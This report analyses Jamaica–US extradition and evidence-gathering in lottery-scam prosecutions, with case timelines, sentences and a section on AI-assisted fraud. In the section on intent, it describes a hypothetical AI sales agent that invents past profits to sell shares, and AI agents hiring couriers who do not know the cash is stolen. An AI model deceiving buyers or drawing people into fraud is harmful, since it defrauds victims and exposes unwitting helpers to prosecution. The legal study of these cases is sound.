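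At the committal hearing, Jamaica's Director of Public Prosecutions presents the American case to a magistrate. The magistrate decides whether the person in court is the one the United States wants, whether the offence is extraditable, and whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a trial if the crime had happened in Jamaica. The magistrate does not decide guilt. Sworn testimony from the United States is admissible in writing, so an elderly victim does not have to fly to Kingston. Wilson says the evidence usually comes from accomplices, convicts or informants, so a money mule caught in Florida can help extradite the organiser.

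Jamaica must wait 15 days before surrendering a suspect who loses. During that time, the suspect can apply to the Supreme Court for habeas corpus, an order that makes the state justify the detention to a court. The case can continue to the Court of Appeal, and Jamaica cannot surrender the suspect until it is over. The judges can release the suspect if extradition would be unjust or oppressive because the offence is trivial, too much time has passed, or the accusation is in bad faith. The first ground could matter for frauds that become profitable when AI makes talking to victims cheap, since a single $35 delivery fee looks trivial. Prosecutors would need to charge many such payments together.

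The minister then decides whether to sign the warrant of surrender. The minister must refuse on the same grounds of injustice or oppression, and may refuse if, for example, the suspect could face the death penalty. If Jamaica still holds the suspect two months after the first day it could have surrendered them, or one month after the minister signed, the suspect can ask the Supreme Court for release.

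Review usually takes far longer than any of these deadlines. In *Montique (Hartford) v Commissioner of Corrections and DPP* (vLex), police arrested the suspect on 23 June 2004 and the magistrate committed him on 4 October, 12 days after the hearing began. The Court of Appeal gave its judgment in November 2007. The hearing can also be slow. In the case of a man named McCoon, it lasted from December 2021 to March 2023, and the Jamaica Observer (2024) reported on his Supreme Court challenge 19 months later.

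Suspects can avoid all this by consenting in writing after a magistrate explains their right to a hearing. The minister can then order surrender at once, without the 15-day wait. Roshard Carty, who took more than $600,000 from a retired woman in Washington state, consented after his arrest on 21 August 2025 and was in the United States for arraignment on 23 October, nine weeks later. These dates come from *Jamaican national sentenced to prison for lottery scam*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington. Carty had been indicted nine months before his arrest, so even in this fast case, most of the time between indictment and arraignment passed before the extradition procedure began.

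Caribbean governments are working on a simpler procedure among themselves. The Parliament of Grenada's *CARICOM Arrest Warrant Bill 2026* (2026) would let participating members of the Caribbean Community execute one another's arrest warrants, with a voluntary surrender option similar to Jamaica's. The bill would not change how they handle American requests.

### Dual criminality and the charges named in the request

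Defence lawyers have used dual criminality to challenge the American charges. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2017), attorneys for the eight suspects whom Jamaica sent to North Dakota had argued that Jamaican law has no offences of mail or wire fraud.

The argument is weak because courts compare what the suspect did, and the names of the crimes do not have to match. In the 2001 case, the suspect claimed that an American chemist's report of "marijuana" did not prove that he had dealt in "ganja" as Jamaica defines it. The judges rejected this, and one of them, Karl Harrison, concluded from earlier cases that the facts of the offence matter more than its definition in either country. Under this test, Jamaica can ignore the American wire, because lying about a prize to get money would be a crime in Jamaica too. Some treaties address the problem directly. One American treaty, published by the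 United Nations (1984), makes a crime extraditable even if one of its elements exists only to give the federal government jurisdiction.

A related rule, called specialty, limits the requesting state to the offences for which Jamaica surrendered the suspect. The United States can also try lesser offences that the same facts prove. For any other offence, it needs the minister's consent unless the suspect has first had a chance to leave the country. If fifty more victims of a fraud come forward after the surrender, prosecutors therefore cannot simply add charges for them. Suspects who consent to extradition keep this protection, and the official consent form lists every offence for which the requesting state wants them.

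The requested state can do little if a foreign court breaks the rule. According to the summary of *Morrison, Richard v The Minister of Justice* in the Supreme Court of Jamaica, American prosecutors tried Richard Morrison, a Jamaican, on charges that were not in his extradition order, and Jamaica tried and failed to get him back. He had to sue his own government, which admitted negligence and a breach of his constitutional rights. According to the Court of Appeal of Jamaica, he filed the claim in November 2013 and obtained judgment on that admission in November 2016.

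### States that keep their own nationals

The extradition treaty between the United States and Jamaica does not require either country to surrender its own citizens. Jamaica's Extradition Act lets the minister decide case by case whether to refuse a request because the suspect is Jamaican, but the minister cannot refuse on that ground if the suspect is also a citizen of the requesting state.

Other states cannot choose whether to extradite their own nationals. Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born Brazilians, and Chinese law forbids the surrender of Chinese citizens. The United States tries to remove such exceptions from its treaties where it can. *Senate Executive Report 106-26* describes four new treaties, with Belize, Paraguay, South Africa and Sri Lanka, and lists among their core elements the removal of nationality as a ground for refusing extradition.

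Many international conventions require a state that refuses to extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors may still decide not to charge anyone, and if they do bring charges, most of the evidence they need is abroad.

A country usually has jurisdiction to try its own nationals for defrauding people abroad. A Brazilian who phones American pensioners from São Paulo commits part of the crime in Brazil, so Brazil can prosecute on the basis of territory. If the offender worked abroad and then went home, as a Chinese manager of a scam centre in Myanmar might, the home country must rely on the offender's nationality.

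### A fraud spread over four countries

AI can add another country to a fraud, the one where the model runs. For example, an operator in Jamaica might use a language model on servers in the United States to deceive a victim in Canada, who pays into an account in Panama.

| Country | Connection to the fraud | Likely ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | The operator gave the instructions there | Territory, perhaps nationality | The victim and most records are abroad |
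| United States | The model produced the messages there | Territory | Its courts disagree about how much use of US wires is enough |
| Canada | The victim read the messages and paid | Territory, effects | The operator is out of reach |
| Panama | The account received the money | Territory, probably for money laundering | The account may lead only to a mule |

At least three of these countries have a plausible claim, and the United States may have one too. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, any use of US wires seems to be enough for the Fourth Circuit, so sending prompts and answers over them might make the fraud a US crime even though the operator and victim are both abroad. In New York, prosecutors would have to show that the wires were a core component of the scheme. The fake dating agency that OpenAI found in Cambodia, which targeted young men in Indonesia, would raise this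 question if its prompts went through American servers. If the operator runs a downloaded model on a computer at home, the second country is no longer involved, but Jamaica and Canada could still prosecute.

AI mostly adds to the overlap between countries' claims to jurisdiction. When four countries could prosecute, each has some reason to wait for another. They also have to find out who the operator is. The Canadian police may have only a false name, a messaging account and the name of a Panamanian account holder who has never met the organiser. A Jamaican magistrate can't commit a suspect known only as "the person who wrote the prompts" for extradition, because the magistrate has to be satisfied that the right person is in court. The model's provider may hold the best evidence, such as payment details and the prompts.

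### Intent when software chose the words

Fraud requires a guilty state of mind, and having AI write the lie mostly doesn't make this harder to prove against someone who set out to defraud. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, concludes that AI leaves a user's criminal liability essentially unchanged, just as the help of a human accomplice would. The operator of a lottery scam knows there is no prize, whatever words the model uses to announce it. Prompts can even make intent easier to prove, because they record what the operator wanted, while a lie told by telephone may leave no record.

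The harder case is a person who gives an AI agent a lawful goal that the agent pursues by unlawful means. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026) makes this the first of its three scenarios. Suppose a man tells an agent to sell shares in a real business, and the agent invents past profits. He did not order the lie, so prosecutors would have to look at what he learned later and what he did about it. US law also allows proof by willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts. If he ignored buyers' complaints and kept the money, a jury could well infer that he knew. The agent's text might mention a possible scam, as some models' text did in Squire's experiment. That text alone would not prove that he knew, but a log showing that he had read it would be strong evidence.

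Krook's second scenario is an anonymous user whose intent nobody knows, which is closer to the usual difficulty in cross-border fraud. His third involves teams of AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. Someone hired to collect a parcel of cash might not know that it is stolen, and the law generally does not hold such an "innocent agent" responsible for a crime someone else planned. This arrangement would hinder investigators who start with the mule, because a mule who has dealt only with software cannot identify the organiser.

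The American law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) wrote in August that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes a computer intrusion. The firm was discussing the hacking statute, but a fraud case would raise much the same question. In a lawsuit over an AI browser agent, a court rejected the argument that the agent automatically inherits its user's authorisation, according to Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously*. In a 2024 civil case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Neither ruling settles what a criminal court would require, since a company can be negligent without intending to deceive anyone.

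The US government has so far treated AI agents as tools. Forkast reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who misuse AI, on the assumption that a human directs the agent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* doubts that existing criminal law is adequate and urges legislatures and enforcement agencies to prepare for cases in which an agent misbehaves. The government's assumption is reasonable for the frauds that make up most complaints to the FBI, because someone decided to deceive people and collects the proceeds.

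Prosecutors could also charge the companies that supply the AI, but the legal standard for aiding someone else's crime is high. Just Security contrasts Backpage, whose staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered, with FedEx, which kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after warnings. Juries convicted Backpage executives, but the Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx during the trial. A company that offers a general chatbot looks more like FedEx, while a Telegram vendor who sells face-swapping software specifically to scammers looks more like Backpage.

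Britain's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence has made it easier to convict large companies. A large organisation anywhere in the world can be guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit in the UK or against UK customers. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that this is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the company intended anything. They must still prove that an associated person committed the fraud, which may be difficult if software generated the false statement and no employee knew about it. The offence does not apply to a small group of scammers using rented accounts.

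Krook would extend strict liability to users and to the people whom AI agents hire, for risks that are common knowledge, and would create a separate intent-based offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Under the first proposal, a courier could be punished even if the agent had deceived them. Both proposals could also fail the dual criminality test for extradition, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If Canada adopted such an offence and Jamaica did not, a Jamaican court might refuse to commit the suspect. Prosecutors seeking extradition would do better to charge ordinary fraud whenever they can prove it, since nearly every country already punishes it.

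## The record of Jamaican lottery-scam prosecutions

By January 2009 the US embassy in Kingston had cabled Washington about the money that lottery scamming was bringing into western Jamaica. The embassy estimated that victims had sent more than $30 million to the island. The Gleaner (2011) reported on the cable and described many of the scammers as young people from the west. Most defendants in later American cases whose homes are known also came from the west, either from Montego Bay or the neighbouring parish of Hanover.

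Later estimates are far higher and less precise. *Man said to be Jamaican lottery scam kingpin gets 6 years* (Nicholson, 2018) cites an FTC estimate that lottery scams could be a billion-dollar-a-year industry in Jamaica. The FBI's 2025 total for reported lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud from all countries was less than a fifth of that. The billion-dollar figure is possible if most victims never complain, but nobody has shown how to derive it.

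### The joint task force and the fight over names

In March 2009 ICE and the Jamaica Constabulary Force, the national police, agreed to form a joint task force, Project JOLT (Jamaican Operations Linked to Telemarketing). Callender (2013) told a US Senate committee that its job was to break up the scam organisations and recover the money. At the public launch that May, Jamaica's police commissioner, Hardley Lewin, spoke of working to "minimize and eventually eradicate" the scams (ICE, *U.S. and Jamaica launch international task force to combat telemarketing fraud*, 2009).

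The task force recovered little money at first. By April 2012 it had seized $1.1 million, an ICE official told the Associated Press (2012). That was less than 4 per cent of what the embassy thought victims had sent before the task force started.

Jamaica had its own reasons to act, because the scams were contributing to local violence. Jamaican police told American officials that gangs used the proceeds to smuggle weapons into Jamaica and drugs into the United States, according to an ICE bulletin. Gangs also shot at one another over lead lists, the lists of names that callers buy, and Callender testified that some of this violence had spread to Costa Rica. The lists were valuable because a single name might bring in a pensioner's life savings. Wholesalers charged as much as $5.50 a name, or $1,100 for a list of 200.

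The most quoted figure for this violence comes from a 2015 trial in North Dakota, where testimony attributed 1,000 Jamaican murders over ten years to scamming. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Man Sentenced to Prison for Involvement in International Lottery Fraud Scheme* repeats the figure without explaining who counted the murders or how. Attributing a killing to scamming requires knowing the motive, and a gang that runs guns, drugs and scams has several reasons to shoot at its rivals. The number is therefore a rough guess, though the testimony is good evidence that Jamaican and American investigators saw a strong link between scamming and murder.

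### The 2013 law and convictions in Jamaica

Jamaica's main legal response was the Law Reform (Fraudulent Transactions) (Special Provisions) Act, which came into force on 28 March 2013 (Jamaica's Ministry of Justice, *The Law Reform (Fraudulent Transactions) (Special Provisions)*, 2013). It created offences covering lottery scams and other advance-fee frauds, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and allowed courts to order restitution to victims, according to Jamaica's ambassador in HuffPost. The South Florida Times reported that the security minister, Peter Bunting, promised a "vastly accelerated number of successful prosecutions".

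One of the new offences is knowingly possessing identity information, which makes a local trial easier when the victims are abroad. If police find a list of elderly Americans in a suspect's house, the list can be central evidence, and prosecutors may not need to prove that someone lied to a particular victim.

Arrests followed quickly, starting with eight in September 2013, when American agents and Jamaican detectives simultaneously raided locations in four parishes, according to ICE's *HSI, Jamaican law enforcement arrest 8 in lottery scam* (2013). By March 2015 police had arrested more than 500 people under the Act and seized assets worth billions of dollars, Bunting said in the Jamaica Observer's *More than 500 arrested under Lotto Scam Act* (2015). He presumably meant Jamaican dollars, each then worth slightly less than one US cent.

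It is much harder to find out what happened to those 500 people. Bunting said some cases had ended in convictions, but the report of his speech gives no number. There seems to be no later public count of people charged or convicted under the Act, so nobody outside the government can calculate a conviction rate.

A few cases give some idea of the sentences. In October 2015, Jamaica Observer's *Five men sentenced for lottery scamming* (2015) reported on convictions in the St James Circuit Court in Montego Bay. The judge fined two of the men, a bar operator and a wood carver, J$250,000 each (roughly US$2,100), with two years in prison if they did not pay. Both also received three-year prison sentences, suspended for three years, which they would serve only if they offended again. The judge fined a third man, aged 20, J$100,000, with 12 months in prison if he did not pay.

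These sentences are far below the 20-year maximum, and a scammer could make back a US$2,100 fine from one victim. Five men in one court are too few to show what sentence is typical, and they may have been minor participants against whom police could prove little. Still, a Florida judge sentenced Damion Barrett to 46 months in the same year, so a Jamaican suspect would understandably prefer a trial at home.

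Prosecutors have kept using the Act. In *Regina v Randy Beckford and Kidani Reid*, a case registered in 2018, Jackson-Haisley (2021) sentenced two men whom the court in Montego Bay had convicted of possessing identity information. In a separate case, *Demetri Hemmings v R*, Pusey (2020) called the Act "an important recent addition to our criminal law" in an appeal judgment delivered almost two years after the hearing ended.

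### North Dakota

The first large American prosecution began because an 82-year-old woman lost her life savings in 2011. Nicholson reports that investigators in North Dakota started work the following year and called the case Operation Hard Copy. They eventually charged 26 people in Jamaica and the United States in one indictment and charged others separately.

The first defendant to go to trial was Sanjay Williams of Montego Bay, who started as a caller, then found that selling lead lists paid better. He sold them to about 400 scammers, all of whom prosecutors considered his co-conspirators. Even if everyone else in the indictment had bought a list from him, more than nine in ten of his customers were not charged in it.

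Williams's trial took six and a half days, and an officer from Jamaica's lottery scam task force testified as an expert. In May 2015 the jury convicted Williams of two conspiracies and 35 counts of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Lottery Fraud Defendant Sanjay Williams Found Guilty*. By then 11 other defendants had pleaded guilty and 14 were still in Jamaica. Williams received 20 years in prison, by far the longest sentence in any of these cases, and was ordered to repay $5,672,561. He had threatened to kill one victim's sons when the victim stopped paying, and another victim of the conspiracy took her own life.

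The cases of the 14 defendants in Jamaica are a good test of extradition because the United States requested all of them together. Jamaica issued the warrants on 29 February 2016. Police arrested seven people on 30 March and an eighth the next day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Defendants Arrested in Jamaica*. In November they found Lavrick Willocks, whom prosecutors considered the leader, hiding in a hotel garden in Kingston, and in December they caught Tristan Fisher.

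Jamaica surrendered the first eight more than a year after their arrest. Police caught Willocks seven months after the others, but he gave up his right to contest extradition and was already in North Dakota when the eight arrived. Fisher was still in custody and four people were still at large, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Extradited from Jamaica to North Dakota to Face Lottery Fraud Charges*. In the spring or early summer of 2017, three to four years after starting the extradition process, the United States had nine of the 14.

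Willocks pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six years in October 2018. Prosecutors had asked for about that much because he had cooperated and his plea had led several others to plead guilty. His mother, Dahlia Hunter, who had lived with him in the mansion where he ran the scam, was sentenced to about a year and a half, which she had already served. Nicholson wrote that all the defendants had by then pleaded guilty or been convicted, which can be true only if police had since caught the four fugitives.

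By 2018 investigators had identified at least 95 victims, who had lost more than $5.8 million. The judge ordered Willocks to repay $1.5 million. When police arrested him, he had cash worth nearly $12,000, less than 1 per cent of the $1.5 million. He also had some jewellery and Rolex watches, which the court ordered sold for the victims.

### The extradited defendants

Barrett was the first person Jamaica extradited over a lottery scam. The table adds the later cases, with a dash for each missing detail. Most of the dates come from the Justice Department's press releases.

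| Defendant | Offences | Indictment | Arrest | Surrender | Sentence | Loss | Prison | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damion Barrett | 2008–2012 | Aug 2012 | Jan 2015 | Feb 2015 | 2015 | – | 46 months | $94,456 |
| Dahlia Hunter and seven others | – | by May 2015 | Mar 2016 | mid-2017 | Oct 2018 (Hunter) | $5.8m (whole ring) | about 18 months (Hunter) | – |
| Lavrick Willocks | – | by May 2015 | Nov 2016 | by mid-2017 | Oct 2018 | $5.8m (whole ring) | 72 months | $1.5m |
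| Greg Clarke | 2013–2015 | Apr 2019 | – | by May 2022 | 2022 | – | 36 months | – |
| Antony Stewart | 2010–2016 | Dec 2019 | – | 2022 | Jan 2025 | – | 84 months | $1,104,042 |
| Adrian Lawrence | 2013–2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 | Feb 2023 | July 2026 | $5.6m | 66 months | $5.4m |
| Dwayne Anderson | 2010–2017 | Feb 2023 | July 2024 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2025 | $181,000 | 63 months | $181,076 |
| Sherwayne Bellinfantie | 2015–2019 | Mar 2022 | July 2023 | June 2025 | – | over $400,000 | – | – |
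| Roshard Carty | 2020–2024 | Nov 2024 | Aug 2025 | Oct 2025 | May 2026 | over $600,000 | 36 months | – |
| Jordan Trought | 2021–2025 | – | Aug 2025 | by June 2026 | – | over $9m (whole ring) | – | $6,166,227 (agreed) |
| Sefton Stewart | 2019–2024 | – | – | Mar 2026 | Oct 2026 | $3.4m | 72 months | – |
| Troy Williams | 2019–2023 | – | – | – | July 2026 | – | 78 months | – |
| Jenel Rowe | 2025 | state warrant | – | Aug 2026 | – | $80,000 | – | – |

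Lawrence was handed over from Panama, according to a Jamaica Observer report at the time, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican National Sentenced to 66 Months in Prison* places his arrest in Jamaica. The Observer report is more likely to be right because it relied on the police in Panama and appeared within days of his first court appearance, while the Justice Department's release came out more than three years later.

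Excluding Lawrence, Jamaica surrendered at least 19 people in these cases between February 2015 and August 2026, or fewer than two a year. The real number is higher if some surrenders got no publicity.

Several cases each concern one main victim. Anderson took $181,000 from a California woman over seven years and finally persuaded her to fly to Jamaica with $1,600 in cash to collect her prize, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican National Extradited for Scheme to Defraud American Citizen*. Bellinfantie is charged with taking more than $400,000 from an 85-year-old in Arizona by combining a sweepstakes story with a false romance. Carty persuaded an isolated retiree to sell her home. When she tried to break off contact, he sent pizzas and tow trucks to her address, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington.

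So American prosecutors will seek extradition for a single victim if the loss is large enough. The $80,000 loss in Rowe's case is the smallest known loss in the table, and Barrett's restitution order was slightly larger. No case in the table involves only the small losses typical of the frauds that AI makes profitable.

Trought, at the other end, belonged to a ring that took more than $9 million from over 200 elderly people between 2015 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican National Pleads Guilty To Role In International Sweepstakes Scam*. He joined in 2021, became one of its leaders, and is accountable for the $6.2 million that more than 100 victims lost after he joined. Some of the money went to his car business in Jamaica. He faces up to 30 years in prison.

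Prison terms do not closely match the losses. Of the ten extradited people whose prison terms are known, six received more than five years. Anderson got 63 months for $181,000, Lawrence got 66 months for a scheme that took thirty times as much, and Carty got 36 months for more than $600,000. Federal judges also consider factors such as cooperation and criminal record, so a prospective scammer could not predict the punishment from the amount stolen.

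American authorities also lose control over an extradited offender when his prison term ends. Prosecutors in Carty's case feared he would return to fraud, and they told the judge that probation officers could not effectively supervise him once he was back in Jamaica.

### Where the time goes

Five cases have dates complete enough to separate the stages. Barrett was indicted in the last year of his offences, so his total runs from the indictment.

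| Defendant | Last offence to indictment | Indictment to arrest | Arrest to surrender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett | same year | 29 months | about 1 month | 30 months |
| Lawrence | about 2 years | up to 12 months | about 1 month | 34 months |
| Bellinfantie | 38 months | 16 months | 23 months | 77 months |
| Anderson | 65 months | 17 months | 6 weeks | 83 months |
| Carty | 9 months | 9 months | 9 weeks | 20 months |

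In four of the five cases, the time between arrest and surrender was by far the shortest stage. Jamaica surrendered Anderson six weeks after arresting him, but by then nearly seven years had passed since his last offence. Even an instant extradition hearing would barely have shortened the delay.

Bellinfantie is the exception, having spent 23 months in the Jamaican part of the process, from 3 July 2023 to 12 June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican National Extradited to United States* (2025). The eight North Dakota defendants fought extradition for over a year.

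Suspects in Montego Bay often aren't hiding, and the North Dakota case partly explains why their arrests still come long after indictment. American prosecutors began the extradition process around the end of 2013, but Jamaica didn't issue the arrest warrants until February 2016. The police then took a month to arrest eight people. Most of the wait was therefore for governments to prepare and approve documents, although the record doesn't show which government was slower.

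Cases can also be slow after Jamaica surrenders the defendant, though Jamaica has no part in these delays. Antony Stewart arrived in the United States in 2022, pleaded guilty in August 2023 and was sentenced to 84 months in prison in January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Citizen Sentenced to Prison in Connection with Lottery Scheme*. His scheme had ended more than eight years earlier. Lawrence waited 31 months between his plea and his sentence.

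### Whether the process has become faster

At first sight, extradition has become faster. Clarke arrived about three years after his indictment in April 2019, and Antony Stewart between two and three years after his. The time from indictment to surrender was 18 months for Anderson and 11 months for Carty.

Rowe's case was faster still, taking about eight months from the start of the investigation to her extradition, less time than Carty's took from indictment to arrest. The sheriff of Graves County, Kentucky, opened the investigation in December 2025 after residents received letters announcing a $250 million prize, and US marshals flew Rowe to Nashville on 20 August 2026, according to West Kentucky Star's *Woman from Jamaica extradited to U.S. to face charges*. She then faced a second, domestic extradition from Tennessee to Kentucky.

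Rowe was unusually easy to identify, though. The Gleaner's *Jamaican woman extradited to US over alleged lottery-scamming scheme in Kentucky* (2026) reports that victims were told to pay supposed tax fees into her account and that investigators traced the money there. She also lived in Florida part of the time. Following one deposit would not identify a caller who used a false name and other people's accounts. Still, her case shows that a county sheriff can get a suspect extradited from Jamaica over a fairly small fraud, which few people would have expected in 2012.

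The apparent trend is hard to trust because the public sees only the cases that succeeded. Courts kept the indictments of Clarke, Antony Stewart and Anderson sealed until the men were in the United States. If a grand jury had indicted another scammer in the same month as Carty, and that case took 39 months from indictment to surrender, as Bellinfantie's did, nobody outside the two governments would hear of it until February 2028. Any recent indictment that is already public must have led to a quick surrender, so recent cases would look fast even if nothing had changed.

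Other facts also count against a clear improvement. Barrett's surrender in 2015 came about a month after his arrest, faster than Anderson's or Carty's. Bellinfantie's 23 months is the longest wait from arrest to surrender in the table and one of the most recent. The slow cases from 2019 also ran into the pandemic, which would have delayed any procedure that relies on courts and flights.

A fair test would take every indictment from a given year, sealed or not, and measure the share of suspects who had reached an American court two years later. The Justice Department could run this test because it knows about the sealed cases. The public record shows only that fast surrenders are possible and may have become more frequent. Six of the surrenders with a known date took place between August 2024 and August 2026, compared with two from Jamaica between 2018 and 2023.

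### Accomplices in the United States

Many of the "Jamaican nationals" in the headlines lived in the United States, so they were never extradited. On 2 June 2026, a grand jury in Connecticut indicted six residents of Florida and Virginia, five of them Jamaican citizens. Police had arrested all six by 10 June, according to The Gleaner's *BUSTED* (2026). Barrett's arrest came 29 months after indictment.

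The alleged Connecticut scheme, which dates from 2022, also used victims as unwitting money mules. The group told some victims they had joined a "sponsor programme" and should pass on money from earlier winners. The money actually came from other victims. Four of the accused have pleaded not guilty and are free on bonds of $250,000 each. The other two remain in custody.

Comparing people in the same scheme makes the difference clearer, since the crime and the evidence are largely the same:

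| Scheme | Accomplice in the United States | Organiser or partner in Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Barrett | Sentenced April 2014, 60 months | Surrendered February 2015, 46 months |
| Shaw and Clarke | Sentenced June 2017, 36 months | Surrendered by May 2022, 36 months |
| Diarbakerly and Sefton Stewart | Pleaded guilty August 2025, 37 months | Surrendered March 2026, 72 months |

Police arrested Oneike Barnett in August 2013, a year after the joint indictment, according to ICE's *Man arrested in connection with Jamaican lottery scam* (2013). He was sentenced more than nine months before Barrett reached Florida. The gap between Claude Shaw and Greg Clarke was longer. Shaw collected victims' payments and forwarded them on Clarke's instructions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican National Sentenced for Stealing Money from Elderly Americans*. Clarke appeared in a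 Miami court in May 2022, according to Jamaica Observer's *St James man extradited to US faces court* (2022), well after Shaw's three-year sentence would have ended.

The Michigan case was quicker. Danielle Diarbakerly of Florida pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder the scam's proceeds seven months before Jamaica extradited Sefton Stewart (U.S. Department of Justice, *Jamaican National Extradited To West Michigan Pleads Guilty*, 2026). In October 2026, Stewart received a 72-month prison sentence for his part in taking $3.4 million from 28 people (McClallen, *Jamaican Man Gets 6 Years in Federal Prison*, 2026).

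Some people who handled the money in the United States received longer sentences than most of those in the extradition table. In South Carolina in 2023, a judge sentenced Tyrell Harris to 90 months and Errol Durrant to 80 months for taking in more than $1.7 million and wiring money to Jamaica, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Nationals Sentenced to Federal Prison for Their Roles in Scam*. By contrast, Carlos Ricketts, a Jamaican living in Virginia, received ten months, according to the department's *Virginia Resident Sentenced to Prison in Connection with Lottery Scheme*.

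Public accounts of some cases do not show whether the defendant was extradited. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Man Sentenced to 10 Years in Lottery Fraud Scheme* (2016) describes how Paul Laing received victims' money in Jamaica, but not how he came into American custody. It is also unclear how Tajay Singh of Montego Bay, who received 54 months in Pittsburgh in May 2026, came into custody. He was one of 12 people charged over a scheme that took more than $4.5 million from over 30 victims, according to Ward (2026), in *Man gets 54 months in prison for lottery scam targeting older Americans*. Two months later, the same Pittsburgh judge sentenced Troy Williams to 78 months, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jamaican Man Sentenced to 6.5 Years in Prison* (2026) does mention an extradition in that case. Counting Laing and Singh as extradited because they are Jamaican would overstate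 how productive the extradition process is.

### No allegation of AI use so far

The Justice Department did not allege in any of its announcements of these cases that a defendant used AI. This is unsurprising for the older cases, because Barrett, Clarke, Antony Stewart, Anderson, Lawrence and Bellinfantie are accused or convicted of frauds that ended by 2020, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation.

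Five of the extradited defendants allegedly or admittedly continued their schemes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: Troy Williams, Carty, Sefton Stewart, Trought and Rowe. The methods in their cases were old. Trought's ring phoned or texted people under common names such as "David Miller", Sefton Stewart's ring used fake bank and government documents, and the letters in Rowe's case came by post. Any of the five could have used a chatbot to draft a letter or a script, but prosecutors would have had little reason to mention it because proving fraud did not require it.

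The cases also move too slowly to reveal much about current methods. In the five cases with complete dates, the suspect arrived in the United States 20 to 83 months after the alleged fraud ended. At that pace, a Jamaican scammer who uses AI until the end of 2026 and then stops would first appear in an American court between 2028 and 2033.

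## Getting evidence from another country

The formal procedure for getting records from another country can easily take a year. The public record of the Jamaican cases does not show how much of the delay before indictment was spent waiting for foreign records.

### One request for a caller's records

Suppose an FBI agent in Florida has the Jamaican mobile number from which someone called a victim. The agent wants the account holder's name, the payments on the account and a list of calls. The telephone company is in Kingston, where an American subpoena has no force, so the agent needs mutual legal assistance. The rules are in the US Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty Between the United States of America and Jamaica* (1989), in force since July 1995, and the Parliament of Jamaica's *Mutual Assistance (Criminal Matters) Act* (1995).

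The agent first drafts a request, which under the treaty must identify the investigating agency, the subject of the investigation, the evidence wanted and its purpose. The Central Authority of Jamaica's *Guidelines for Foreign Countries Seeking Mutual Legal Assistance from Jamaica* (2001) add to this list the legal elements of the offence and a summary of facts that clearly connects the suspect with the offence.

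The model form in the guidelines also requires the name of the person under investigation, even if nobody has been charged. In a lottery scam, the agent is often hoping to learn that name from the records. But the treaty requires identities only "to the extent necessary and possible", so the agent can reasonably give the number and the caller's false name, though a strict lawyer in Kingston could send the request back.

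The draft then waits for review by the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the American central authority. Once its lawyers approve the draft, they send it to their Jamaican counterparts without going through an embassy.

Jamaica's central authority is the minister of justice, who by 2001 had delegated nearly all of this work to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The request waits again there because the prosecutors also have their own cases. If they accept it, they give written authorisation for the records to be produced. A Supreme Court judge or a magistrate can then order someone from the telephone company to bring the records to a hearing, so the request also has to wait for a court date.

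The company's employee signs a certificate stating that the company made the records around the time of the events, as a regular part of its business, and that any copies are true. The treaty requires no further proof of these points, so the employee does not have to travel to Florida. The judge certifies the documents and sends them to the central authority, which forwards them to Washington. If Jamaica needs the originals for its own case, it can keep them for now and send certified copies.

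The agent may use the records only for the purpose stated in the request. If the call list exposes a second, unrelated scammer, the agent needs Jamaica's consent before using it against that person.

None of these steps has a deadline in days. The treaty obliges Jamaica to examine a request "promptly" and carry it out "expeditiously".

### Why requests come back or fail

Leaving one fact out of a request to Jamaica can add weeks, because the country's central authority accepts additional information only in writing, as a supplemental request. Its guidelines encourage foreign lawyers to ask about the wording before they send the request.

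Outright refusal is less of a risk in fraud cases, because most grounds for refusal concern political or military offences, persecution or national security. Dual criminality is an optional requirement under both the treaty and the Act, and a lottery scam would meet it anyway.

However, one ground for refusal in the Act as Parliament passed it could matter. Jamaica must refuse a request about conduct for which a Jamaican court has already convicted or acquitted the person. If American investigators had later wanted records about the conduct for which the court in Montego Bay fined three men in 2015, Jamaica would have had to refuse a request about any of them. The treaty does not list this ground. A light sentence in Jamaica can therefore block both extradition and American requests for evidence.

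Jamaica can also postpone acting on a request if doing so would interfere with its own investigation, or for any other reason its central authority considers good enough. It must give notice and propose a new date.

The country that receives a request for evidence pays most of the cost of answering it. The requesting country pays for travel, expert witnesses, interpreters, transcripts and private lawyers, and the receiving country pays for everything else except extraordinary expenses. If AI-driven fraud leads the United States to send Jamaica many more requests, Jamaica will have to pay for most of the additional court hearings and legal work.

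### When Jamaica needs American records

A prosecutor who wants to try the caller in Jamaica also needs evidence from abroad, in this case from the United States. Under US law, a subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name, a payment method and call records. Most other records require a court order, and the contents of messages require a warrant based on probable cause. The Jamaican police therefore have to meet an unfamiliar legal standard to get the messages that show the lie.

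Jamaica's 1995 Act may make it harder to get evidence early in a case. Its specific provision on search warrants lets the central authority ask another country for one once a criminal proceeding has begun in Jamaica, but police usually need the messages before they can charge anyone. A more general section also covers investigations, so Jamaica can probably ask earlier.

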